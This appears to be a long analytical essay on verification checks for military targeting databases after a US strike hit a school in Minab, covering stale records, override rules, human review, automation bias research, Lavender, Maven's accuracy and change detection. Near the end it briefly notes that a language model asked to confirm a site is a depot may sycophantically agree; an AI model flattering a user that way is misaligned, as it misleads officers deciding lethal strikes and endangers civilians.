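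| 8. Last look and abort | Has anything changed since approval? | A fresh image or live video, and a tested link | A reviewer confirms the target and can still stop the attack | Do not launch, or abort |
| 9. Reassessment | What did the first strike reveal? | Images of the impact, reports from the ground | Someone confirms the target again | Stop further strikes and look for records with the same fault |

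### Genuine evidence and the right building

Generative AI has made it easy to fake a photograph or a phone call. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes that the evidence behind an attack should be at least 95 percent likely to be authentic in a populated area, and at least 85 percent in an uninhabited one. If the evidence falls short, the proposed procedure returns "defer" and the commander waits.

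The chance that an image is authentic after it passes a test depends on how far the analyst trusted the source beforehand. If a test passes 99 percent of authentic images and 1 percent of fakes, a pass multiplies the odds that an image is authentic by 99. An image that had a 50 percent chance of being authentic now has a 99 percent chance, but one from a source that has been honest 10 percent of the time reaches only about 92 percent, so the commander has to wait.

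The 95 percent standard looks too low for a long target list. If 1,000 targets each relied on one image that had only just passed, about 50 of the images would be fake. The method also uses signed records of a file's origin, which a screenshot removes, so plenty of genuine material would fail. It also can't detect when a genuine image is out of date, and nobody has suggested that the old images of Minab were forged.

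When a system checks a target's location, the margin of error matters as much as the coordinates. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts the Minab school fewer than 100 yards from the naval base. If a record gives one point for a whole compound, a reviewer can't tell which building it describes, so every building needs its own outline and entry. The officer who located the wrong building in Belgrade was off by about 300 metres. Software could have rejected his estimate only if he had been required to enter his method and its likely error.

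### What the building is used for

Clinics and depots can both have a flat roof and a loading bay, so these features shouldn't count towards the check on a building's function. Ammunition crates and soldiers on guard would count, though some hospitals also have guards. Analysts need to record which sign convinced them so that a later reviewer can look for it in a new picture.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says commands should consider criteria for positive identification, according to the Los Angeles Times. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the section a "key update". But a command could comply with the doctrine by considering such criteria without adopting any.

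Independent confirmation requires software to track where each source got its information. Two satellite images give weak confirmation if one analyst reads both and already knows the label. A second analyst who hasn't seen the label would provide a better test. The closest US practice is target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is, as the Los Angeles Times explains. But they can only review disagreements they can find, and the 2019 note on the Minab school was in another system.

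### Public listings and people nearby

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines. Such a search could have found plenty of information about the school in Minab. Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of the school's official website, which placed it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound.

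The search should cover the area around the aimpoint, because a search by name or target number would miss a school that nobody had linked to the record. This will produce many false alarms, since a real naval base can have a school next door. Building outlines can also help here by showing whether the school is across the road, which calls for care with the weapon, or under the aimpoint, which means the record is probably wrong.

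Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. If a map conflicts with the target record, the system should therefore send the record to a person, who might reasonably conclude that the map is wrong. Finding no conflict proves little in a town that few people have mapped.

Checking for civilians takes more local knowledge. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian harm teams helped draw up no-strike lists, told commanders where many civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. The time of day can matter as much as the weapon, since striking a lawful target beside a school is far less dangerous to children at night than on a school morning. If planners find children where the record lists sailors, they should recheck what the building is instead of choosing a smaller bomb.

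### The last look, and the next strike

US reviewers ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only if something looks odd. This seems backwards because, as Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information have little reason to doubt the target without that comparison. Software could run the comparison for every target and show the reviewer both images.

A last look at the target is useful only if somebody can still stop the strike. If a missile flies for 40 minutes and can take new orders in flight, an officer watching live video has most of that time to abort. If it can't, the last chance to abort is at launch, so the look should come minutes before launch. Staff should also test the link and name the person on duty who may give the order to abort. In Belgrade, a last-minute warning reached people who misunderstood it.

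When missiles arrive seconds apart, as some Minab witnesses described, a commander has no time to reassess between them. The commander has to treat them as one attack and finish every check before launching any of them.

After a strike, there is time to learn from it before the next one. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes three stages of damage assessment. The first two cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and staff finished them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said the Pentagon's separate inquiry was supposed to replace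 the third stage.

Whoever is right, four months is much too long when the same command is still attacking targets from the same database. Within hours of finding a school in a naval record, staff could search for other compounds where a new wall had appeared and hold those targets until someone had reviewed them. This might delay strikes on hundreds of targets in the middle of a campaign, most of them lawful, but a fault that old probably affects other records too.

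### Blocking checks and advisory checks

A blocking check stops a record from moving forward until the check passes or someone formally overrides it, while an advisory check only shows a warning. The warnings about the age of the data before the Minab strike were advisory in practice. According to Harici, both the old US database and its intended replacement indicated that information needed updating before use. The process required a senior officer's approval but did not require anyone to re-examine the building.

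Good arguments exist for advisory checks over blocking ones. The commander is legally responsible for the attack, and software that refuses to proceed may be wrong. If a server fails or a date format changes, a blocking check could halt lawful attacks while troops are in danger. Officers who face too many false blocks will also demand a way to bypass them and will probably get one.

Those are good reasons to allow overrides, but they don't justify leaving the check out. A warning takes no effort to ignore, and it becomes less informative as it becomes more common. If 600 of 1,000 records carry the same alert, an officer in a hurry learns almost nothing from it about any one record. A blocking check forces somebody to find a new picture or put their name to the decision not to. The evidence from targeting is thin, consisting mainly of what three unnamed sources told CNN about one strike, but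 it does suggest that warnings alone aren't enough when officers are under pressure.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. It is unclear whether any of the new checks can block a strike.

The officer who approves the strike is the natural choice to override a block, since that officer will have to answer for the strike. The analyst who wrote the record shouldn't be able to clear a block on it. Each override should cover only one target, because letting someone clear 400 blocks with one click would make the check advisory again. It should also include a reason and expire after a day or so.

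Officers should also have more freedom to override some checks than others. An officer might reasonably override the limit on the age of imagery for an air base if last month's pictures show a runway full of fighter jets. Nobody should be able to override evidence that a building is a working clinic, because the law presumes that it is civilian. A strike could proceed only if new evidence showed that the clinic had lost its protection, and that needs a separate legal decision.

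For each check, the system should store the result, the observation date and source that the officer saw, and whether anyone opened the image. For each override, it should also record who made it, when and why. The log helps investigators later, but it is more valuable right away. If officers normally override 2 percent of blocks and the figure reaches 60 percent on the eve of a war, a higher headquarters can intervene that night. People outside the command therefore need access to the log. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

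A targeting system must treat missing data as a failed check. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "flag every record whose last observation is more than 37 days old". In many databases, comparing an empty date with a number gives neither true nor false, so the rule doesn't flag records without a date, even though these are the worst ones. The programmer should instead let a record through only if it has an observation date no more than 37 days old.

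A search of the no-strike list has the same weakness. "No match" may mean that the area contains no protected sites or that nobody has looked for them. The software can distinguish the two if it also stores the date of the area's last survey. Without that date, the result should read "unknown", and an unknown result should stop the record as a failure would. Staff will dislike this at first because thousands of old records have gaps, but those records need attention.

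### How often should someone look again?

The ageing model also gives a limit for the currency check. If sites change function at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of a change within *t* years stays at or below a chosen limit *p* as long as:

1 − e^(−rt) ≤ p, and therefore t ≤ −ln(1 − p)/r

If *p* is 0.1 percent and *r* is 1 percent a year, *t* is about 0.1 years, or 37 days. When *p* is small, *t* is close to *p* divided by *r*, so halving the accepted risk means checking twice as often.

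| Rate of change | Interval for a 0.1% limit | Interval for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1% a year | 37 days | 1 year |
| 3% a year | 12 days | 4 months |

A command needs one good observation of each target in the 37 days before attacking it, and another if the attack is delayed beyond that. It doesn't have to photograph every site every 37 days for decades, because what matters is the observation's age at the time of the strike. The three to five years that the former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst described would be too long at every rate in the table.

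The formula requires an accurate value of *r*, but there seems to be no published measurement of it. If the true rate is ten times the assumed one, the risk is about ten times the limit. A command could estimate the rate by rechecking a large random sample of old records. Even if analysts follow 300 sites for a year and find no changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

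An average can also hide big differences between types of site. Say half the targets are large bases that change at 0.2 percent a year and half are rented warehouses that change at 1.8 percent. The average is 1 percent, which gives a 37-day interval for every site. Using separate rates, analysts would recheck the bases every six months and the warehouses every 20 days. With a single interval, they would check the bases more often than necessary, while the risk at the warehouses would be nearly twice what was intended.

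The rate also doesn't stay constant. An army may close 40 depots in one reform, or leave its barracks in the week before a war while displaced families move in. The 37 days would then be far too long. The formula also assumes that the analyst or program that looks again will notice the change, which depends on its accuracy.

### Where the depot record stops

The invented depot record passes the authenticity check because its single satellite image is genuine. It passes the location check because the coordinates are accurate to three metres and fall on the main building. It also provisionally passes the function check, since the army lorries and crates in the 2018 image are decent evidence of how the site was used.

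The record fails the currency check because its image is seven years old and the limit is 37 days. An analyst then has to order a new image. If it shows ambulances and a queue of patients, the target fails the check on function and comes off the list.

If the programmer had used the edit date, the clerk's spelling correction could have made the record look only a few weeks old. The record would then have failed the independent confirmation check, provided the software could detect that the map and the regional summary both came from the same image. If it couldn't, the clinic might still have been found in a health ministry directory during the comparison with open sources.

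The new picture might also be ambiguous. If the satellite passed over on a holiday, for example, it might photograph an empty yard, and the analyst would have a recent image but no evidence of military use. The depot would still fail on function under a strict rule, but it would pass under a loose rule that requires only a recent image.

### What the checks cost

Officials said the pace of the first day in Iran reduced the time available for checks before approval, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. But for a fixed building, staff can do most of the nine checks months ahead. They can trace the sources, draw the outline, establish the function, search public listings and learn when a nearby school opens and closes. Only a fresh image, an updated search for civilians and the last look have to wait.

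The order in which analysts recheck targets should also depend on how soon the attack is. Aydogan reports that before the Iran war, analysts refreshed mobile and high-threat targets first. That order is defensible in the last days before an attack. Months earlier, fixed targets should come first, because a confirmed barracks will probably still be in use as a barracks a month later, while a launcher's position can be out of date by the next morning.

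Scheduled checks cannot keep up with a launcher's position. If a launcher moves every six hours on average, the formula gives a check every 22 seconds to keep the chance of an unnoticed move below 0.1 percent. Somebody therefore has to watch the launcher continuously until the weapon arrives. Beforehand, staff can prepare the no-strike map, the list of features that distinguish a launcher from a water tanker, and the rules for deciding.

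Delay has very different costs in the two cases. Imagine that a drone crew is 95 percent sure it has found a launcher, with a 5 percent chance that the vehicle is a tanker carrying two civilians. Waiting ten minutes for another sensor would remove most of the doubt, but it would give a real launcher a 30 percent chance of firing a missile that kills three people on average. Attacking now means an expected 0.1 civilian deaths, while waiting means about 0.9 deaths on the crew's own side. (The arithmetic can't make an attack lawful by itself, but it does affect how much checking is feasible.)

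For the depot, by contrast, the calculation favors a new look before the strike. At the earlier illustrative rates, about 17 in 1,000 records of that age would describe places that had become civilian. If each held 40 people and a strike killed them all, attacking without a new look would kill an expected 0.7 civilians per target. The new look takes an analyst perhaps half an hour, and a depot is unlikely to disappear while the command waits for a picture.

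Checking fixed sites still has drawbacks. A satellite that photographs old warehouses can't look for launchers at the same time, and cloud can hide a town for a week. A burst of online searches for buildings in one port might warn the enemy, so staff would do better to download maps of the whole country. Some lawful targets will fail the check because nobody can get a picture in time. A few of those may matter, such as a command bunker that directs attacks on the first night. A commander could override the check for these and explain why, but it's hard to believe that many of the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were so urgent.

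The case for shorter checks is strongest when troops are under fire. They may be able to see a gunman in a window, which is better evidence than any file that the building is in military use now. But they often can't see who is in the next room, and an aircrew may match their description to the wrong building, as happened in Kunduz. Checking a target against a no-strike list takes seconds if the aircraft carries the list, so even an emergency is a poor reason to skip it.

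### Weapons that select their own targets

A drone that hunts for radar signals has no target record to consult in flight. Its observations are always fresh, but its signal library and no-strike map can be out of date, so someone should check their dates before launch. In flight, the drone has to confirm at least that it is inside the area and time window its commander approved, that the signal matches a military radar closely enough, that the source is outside every protected zone, and that the drone's sensors and navigation are working. If any of these results is missing, it shouldn't attack. For instance, a drone that has lost its position can't tell whether it is over a firing range or a city.

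A radar receiver can't detect people, so the commander has to determine before launch whether civilians could be harmed anywhere the drone might strike. This is manageable for a half-hour flight over an empty coast, but close to impossible for a six-hour flight over a town, where a market that was closed at launch may be full by noon. Shorter flights and smaller areas therefore provide some of the protection that a human reviewer would provide for a fixed target.

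Operators also need a way to stop the drone's attack after launch. Human Rights Watch includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack among the customary laws of war, and nobody can do that without a radio link to the drone. But if the drone aborts whenever it loses the link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. One compromise is to let it continue without a link only inside a small area, for a short time, and against a type of radar that civilians don't use. Otherwise, losing the link should end the attack, even though the enemy will sometimes exploit this to save a real radar.

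## Can human review make up for checks the software lacks?

US officials say that people make every decision to kill. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March post that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves open what counts as appropriate.

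Witnesses disputed this position at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have answered them directly. The closest thing to an answer is an official's earlier statement to CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command.

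That statement establishes who is answerable for a strike, but the answerable officer may still have no way of knowing that the building on the screen is a school. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence. That depends on what the officer could see, how long he had, and what he could do if he had doubts.

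### What does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a careful reviewer misses one error in five. If a second reviewer is equally careful and misses different errors, the two together miss only one in 25. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The chance that a second reviewer misses an error the first missed is one in five only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both look at a 2018 photograph of a depot that became a clinic in 2022, the second is nearly certain to miss the error too. Adding more reviewers would not help, because the photograph does show a depot.

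Take the earlier illustration, in which 68 of 1,000 seven-year-old records are wrong. Suppose only a fifth of those errors leave any trace in the file, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors that do. One reviewer then finds about 11 of the 68, and a second adds about two. However many people sign, they can't find more than 14. But if a single reviewer gets a new image that shows the change in nine cases out of ten, he finds about 49. (The percentages are invented, but the new image wins by a wide margin under most plausible ones.)

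In an independent review, the reviewer uses evidence the first analyst didn't rely on and reaches a view before learning what the first analyst concluded. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't work for the person who wants the target approved. The CIA's three meetings before the Belgrade bombing met none of these conditions.

### How many people would it take?

At half an hour per file, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working a full eight-hour shift. Two independent reviews of each file would take 125 people. The Army targeting cell that used Maven in exercises had about 20 people. Even if all of them had stopped other work for the day, they would have had less than ten minutes per file. A single officer who approved all 1,000 in one shift would have 29 seconds for each.

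Lyngaas reports that retired general Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the system built at Central Command could handle more than 1,000 targets a day. The command would need the 63 reviewers every day at that rate, and 22 at the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day.

These are small numbers for an organisation with thousands of people working on targets, and reviewers can start on fixed sites before a war. Three people could review 1,000 buildings in 21 working days, within the 37-day limit in the earlier example. The one person left on Central Command's civilian harm team would have needed about three months.

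A surprise attack depends on secrecy, and each additional reviewer might leak the target list. To reduce that risk, the command could mix the 1,000 real targets into a set of 3,000 records and assign the whole set as routine maintenance, so reviewers wouldn't know which sites it plans to strike. This triples the work to 1,500 hours, or nine people for the same 21 days.

Software could also free people for this work, unless the command uses the saved time to pursue more targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At half an hour per target, review takes 50 hours a year for the first and 25 hours a day for the second. A command that buys the system without hiring more reviewers therefore reduces the review time for each target,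 even if nobody intended to.

### Do people trust the software too much?

The usual reason for doubting human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Experiments find both this bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest study, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

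Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with some background in the subject seemed to trust it most, switching in 25 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because in practice rounds with no time limit they got an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

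In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 18.2 percent for the civilians and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

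The cadets did better than the civilians, possibly because of their training, though the study can't show that. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were common. Even the 8.3 percent rate would be high if the pictures showed buildings about to be bombed.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is hard to accept at face value, because only about half the trials had correct advice, so participants would have to have rejected roughly 90 percent of it. Many of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

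The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed this difference and that the study found no automation bias, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

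More detail made people about as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's, which is good only if the information is right. For the invented depot, the detail would be three documents that agree because they all come from one old photograph. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, while prompts to verify the output independently worked best.

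*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people making simulated decisions about whether to kill reversed their own identifications when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, so their behavior in the simulations is better evidence than their written comments.

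### Would targeting staff behave the same way?

The experiments are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, but they are much weaker evidence of how a targeting cell would behave on the first day of a war.

About half of the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong, whereas a real system may be right 95 times out of 100, which makes its errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The test was also only ten pictures long, while a reviewer who spends half an hour on each file reads 16 a day, and a hurried one may read hundreds.

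On the easier pictures, participants could also catch a mistake by looking more closely at the screen. Looking more closely at a photograph taken before the clinic opened would not reveal the clinic. The aircraft experiments also measured only one kind of automation bias, in which someone follows bad advice. They couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. Errors of omission matter most for Minab, where some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Even an officer who distrusts every AI recommendation can make this error, because it results from a missing alert rather than a bad recommendation.

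Overreliance can result from orders as well as psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military can instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior commanders are at fault.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most claims about hurried human review come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used decision-support systems called the Gospel, which recommended buildings and equipment as targets, and Lavender, a database that listed people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said the Gospel generated 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before that.

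Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the magazines +972 and Local Call in 2024, in accounts also shared with The Guardian. They said Lavender had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that the military approved its wide use after finding a sample 90 percent accurate. If the sample was typical of the whole list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added only a "stamp of approval". No comparable error rate for the Gospel seems to be public.

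The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that the database only cross-referenced intelligence sources, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* also says the military has procedures that promote critical use of such systems. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing The Washington Post, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

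The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that an officer under pressure skips. The public evidence can't show how often that happened. The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, but even 60 targets at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. If he was telling the truth, lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews. His commanders had apparently decided that a junior militant wasn't worth more attention, and accepted the errors. That would also fit the finding that Israeli personnel are wary of algorithms when researchers ask them individually.

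A report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, said the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. If those rejections aren't kept, a reviewer can't take earlier analysts' doubts into account.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces had intelligence that Islamic State would attack the airport with a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours on live video and saw the driver visit a suspicious address and load containers into the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation, and the containers probably held water.

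Nobody has reported that an AI recommendation played a part. The evidence was also up to date, so the problem of an old record didn't arise as it did at Minab. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief), errors in execution and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but he said this was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

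The crew had live pictures and hours to study them, but still saw what they expected to see. Removing AI from targeting would therefore not be enough to make human review reliable. *Above the law* (2023), a study of US and Israeli drone strikes, similarly argues that debates about the technology neglect problems in how people and machines work together. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended several measures, including a "red team" whose job is to argue against the strike.

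### What must the reviewer see, and be able to do?

In the invented depot example, the software could first show the reviewer last week's photograph without the label. He would write down what he thinks the building is before seeing the record. The screen would then show the record with the 2018 observation date in plain view and the spelling correction marked as an edit. It would also show that the three supporting documents trace back to one image, along with the 2023 "possible clinic" note and any earlier refusal to approve the site.

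Analysts will correctly object that the label helps them. Without it, a reviewer may fail to recognise a real depot, because a flat roof and a loading bay could belong to almost anything. "Can't tell" therefore has to be an acceptable answer. From that answer, the command learns that the photograph doesn't confirm the record, which a reviewer who already knew the label might never have noticed.

The reviewer needs the power to act on a doubt. If he asks for new imagery, the software should hold the target until he has seen it. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, because an officer with 200 files left will avoid refusing if it requires a memo. If his shift ends before he reaches a file, the file should wait for the next shift. A commander who can't wait can use the formal override, under his own name.

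Even with these measures, most files will be fine, and people are bad at finding rare things. At the earlier illustrative rates, 17 of 1,000 old records describe places that have become civilian. A reviewer who reads 16 files a day would see one about every four days, and might have stopped looking by then. Airports deal with the same problem by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray screen. A command could plant files that label known schools and clinics as depots, provided the software removes them after review, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 planted clinic files, the commander will know before the war that human approval offers little protection.

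## Can AI do the checking, and how would one know that it works?

The simplest reason to let software check old target records is that it doesn't tire after a few hundred files, as people do. A program could compare new and old satellite images of every listed site, and search maps, websites and business listings for schools and clinics there. It could repeat this every month for a whole country, long before anyone planned a war. Both methods would probably have worked at Minab, since the school had a website and its new wall was visible from above.

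Albergotti compares AI in targeting to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, he argues, far fewer deaths than human drivers. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't yet show that AI reduces wrong strikes. Car companies can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but no military seems to have published its wrong strikes per 1,000 targets, with or without AI.

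People who worked on Project Maven are often just as confident. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. One team member, talking about friendly fire, told her that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who promise AI will save lives "don't really specify how". For old target records, at least, it is fairly clear how AI could save lives.

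### How change detection works

Change detection means comparing two images of the same place to find what is different. The program first lines the images up, usually by matching fixed points such as road junctions, so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground. Then it corrects for light, season and camera angle, because a wall's shadow falls in a different place on a December morning than at noon in June. Older methods subtract one image from the other and flag every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold. Newer ones use a neural network trained on pairs of images with the real changes marked, so that it ignores a ripening field and flags a new wall. An analyst, or another program, then has to work out what the change means.

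The program has to start its comparison from the image someone used to choose the label, which for Minab dated from 2013 or earlier. If the image in the Minab file was only about seven years old, as The New York Times reported, it should already have shown a school, and a program that compared it with one from December 2025 might have found no important change.

Cloud is easy to handle if the program returns "no result" for a hidden site instead of "no change". Radar satellites can image a site through cloud, but the image won't show play markings on the ground. Camouflage is harder, since an army can hide lorries under nets or leave dummy ones in an empty yard to make it look occupied. The program will also flag harmless changes, such as a new roof on a barracks.

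The hardest change to detect is a new use that leaves the building unchanged, like the clinic in the hypothetical depot. Comparing images would reveal it only if the satellite passed over at the right hour, so searching public directories is much more likely to catch it. In a small town with no online directory, both methods could fail.

### What a detector does to 1,000 records

Take the 1,000 seven-year-old records from the earlier example, of which 68 are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others:

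| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 61 | 7 | 68 |
| Correct records | 47 | 885 | 932 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

People then review the 108 flagged records. At half an hour each, this takes 54 hours, instead of the 500 needed to read everything. If the reviewers recognise 80 percent of the real errors among them, they find 49, as many as the reviewer in the last section found with new images of all 1,000 sites. On these figures, the detector finds no more errors than careful people with the same pictures would, but it saves nearly nine-tenths of their time. That is a very good reason to use it if nobody would otherwise check the records.

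The seven missed records are the main worry. Before the detector ran, about one record in 15 was wrong, and an officer could see that the evidence was old. Among the 892 records that passed, only about one in 127 is wrong, so the officer is right to trust them more as a group. But each of the seven now carries last week's date and a note that software found no change, instead of a warning about old imagery, so the officer has no reason to open the file. An analyst who vaguely remembers a clinic on that street will probably assume she is mistaken.

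The 90 percent may also be an average over unrepresentative cases, because engineers tend to test detectors on changes visible in images. If only half of the 68 wrong records involve a visible change, a detector that catches 90 percent of those and none of the others would find 31 and miss 37. About one in 25 of the records that pass would then be wrong, but they would look just as safe on the screen.

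With a well-kept list, the problem is instead too many false alerts. If only five records in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector raises about 54 alerts, of which four or five are real. Staff who find that eleven alerts out of twelve are false will start to dismiss them without checking.

Striking more targets can cancel out the detector's benefit. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and her view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. A command that struck 5,000 targets with the detector's help would attack about 34 of the places it missed, even if reviewers caught every flagged error. That is half the 68 it would have hit among 1,000 unchecked targets. At 10,000 targets, it would hit about 68 even with the detector.

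### How accurate is Maven at recognising objects?

The press most often quotes 60 percent as Maven's accuracy. The figure comes from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024 and covers only one task, identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery. According to an article on Nordot, soldiers identified the tank correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

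Earlier results were worse. Kraus writes that when the project first sent its software to Somalia in 2017, the special operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports, also from Manson's book, that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

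These numbers probably measure different things, so they don't show a steady improvement. The tank figure seems to be the share of tanks that the software recognised, while the Somalia figure is the share of detections that were wrong. A model that marks only the most obvious tanks could score badly on the first measure and very well on the second.

There seems to be no public figure newer than the 60 percent. CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically by all accounts, and the recognition models have presumably improved too, so the 60 percent figure is probably out of date. But the recent numbers CSIS gives are about speed. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again.

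Even a recognition model that identified tanks perfectly wouldn't help much with outdated records of buildings. These models match shapes, and a depot can become a clinic without changing shape.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows the same gap. While US forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died and a third lost an arm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports the survivor's account that he and his two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but object recognition can't determine whether the men inside were fighters.

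### Could a language model check the records?

A large language model is better suited to some of this work. It could read a school's website in Persian, identify that three reports share one source, and explain each alert in a sentence that a reviewer can check. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that these models can also process thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. The disappearance of army lorries from a yard in 2021 is one such pattern.

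Albergotti mentions the familiar risks of hallucination, where a model makes things up, and sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user. If an officer asks a model to confirm that a site is a depot, it may find reasons to agree. Giving it only the coordinates and asking what is there would be safer. Palantir's new functions for rechecking intelligence may do something like this, but nobody has published results for them, and there seems to be no public test of any language model on old target records.

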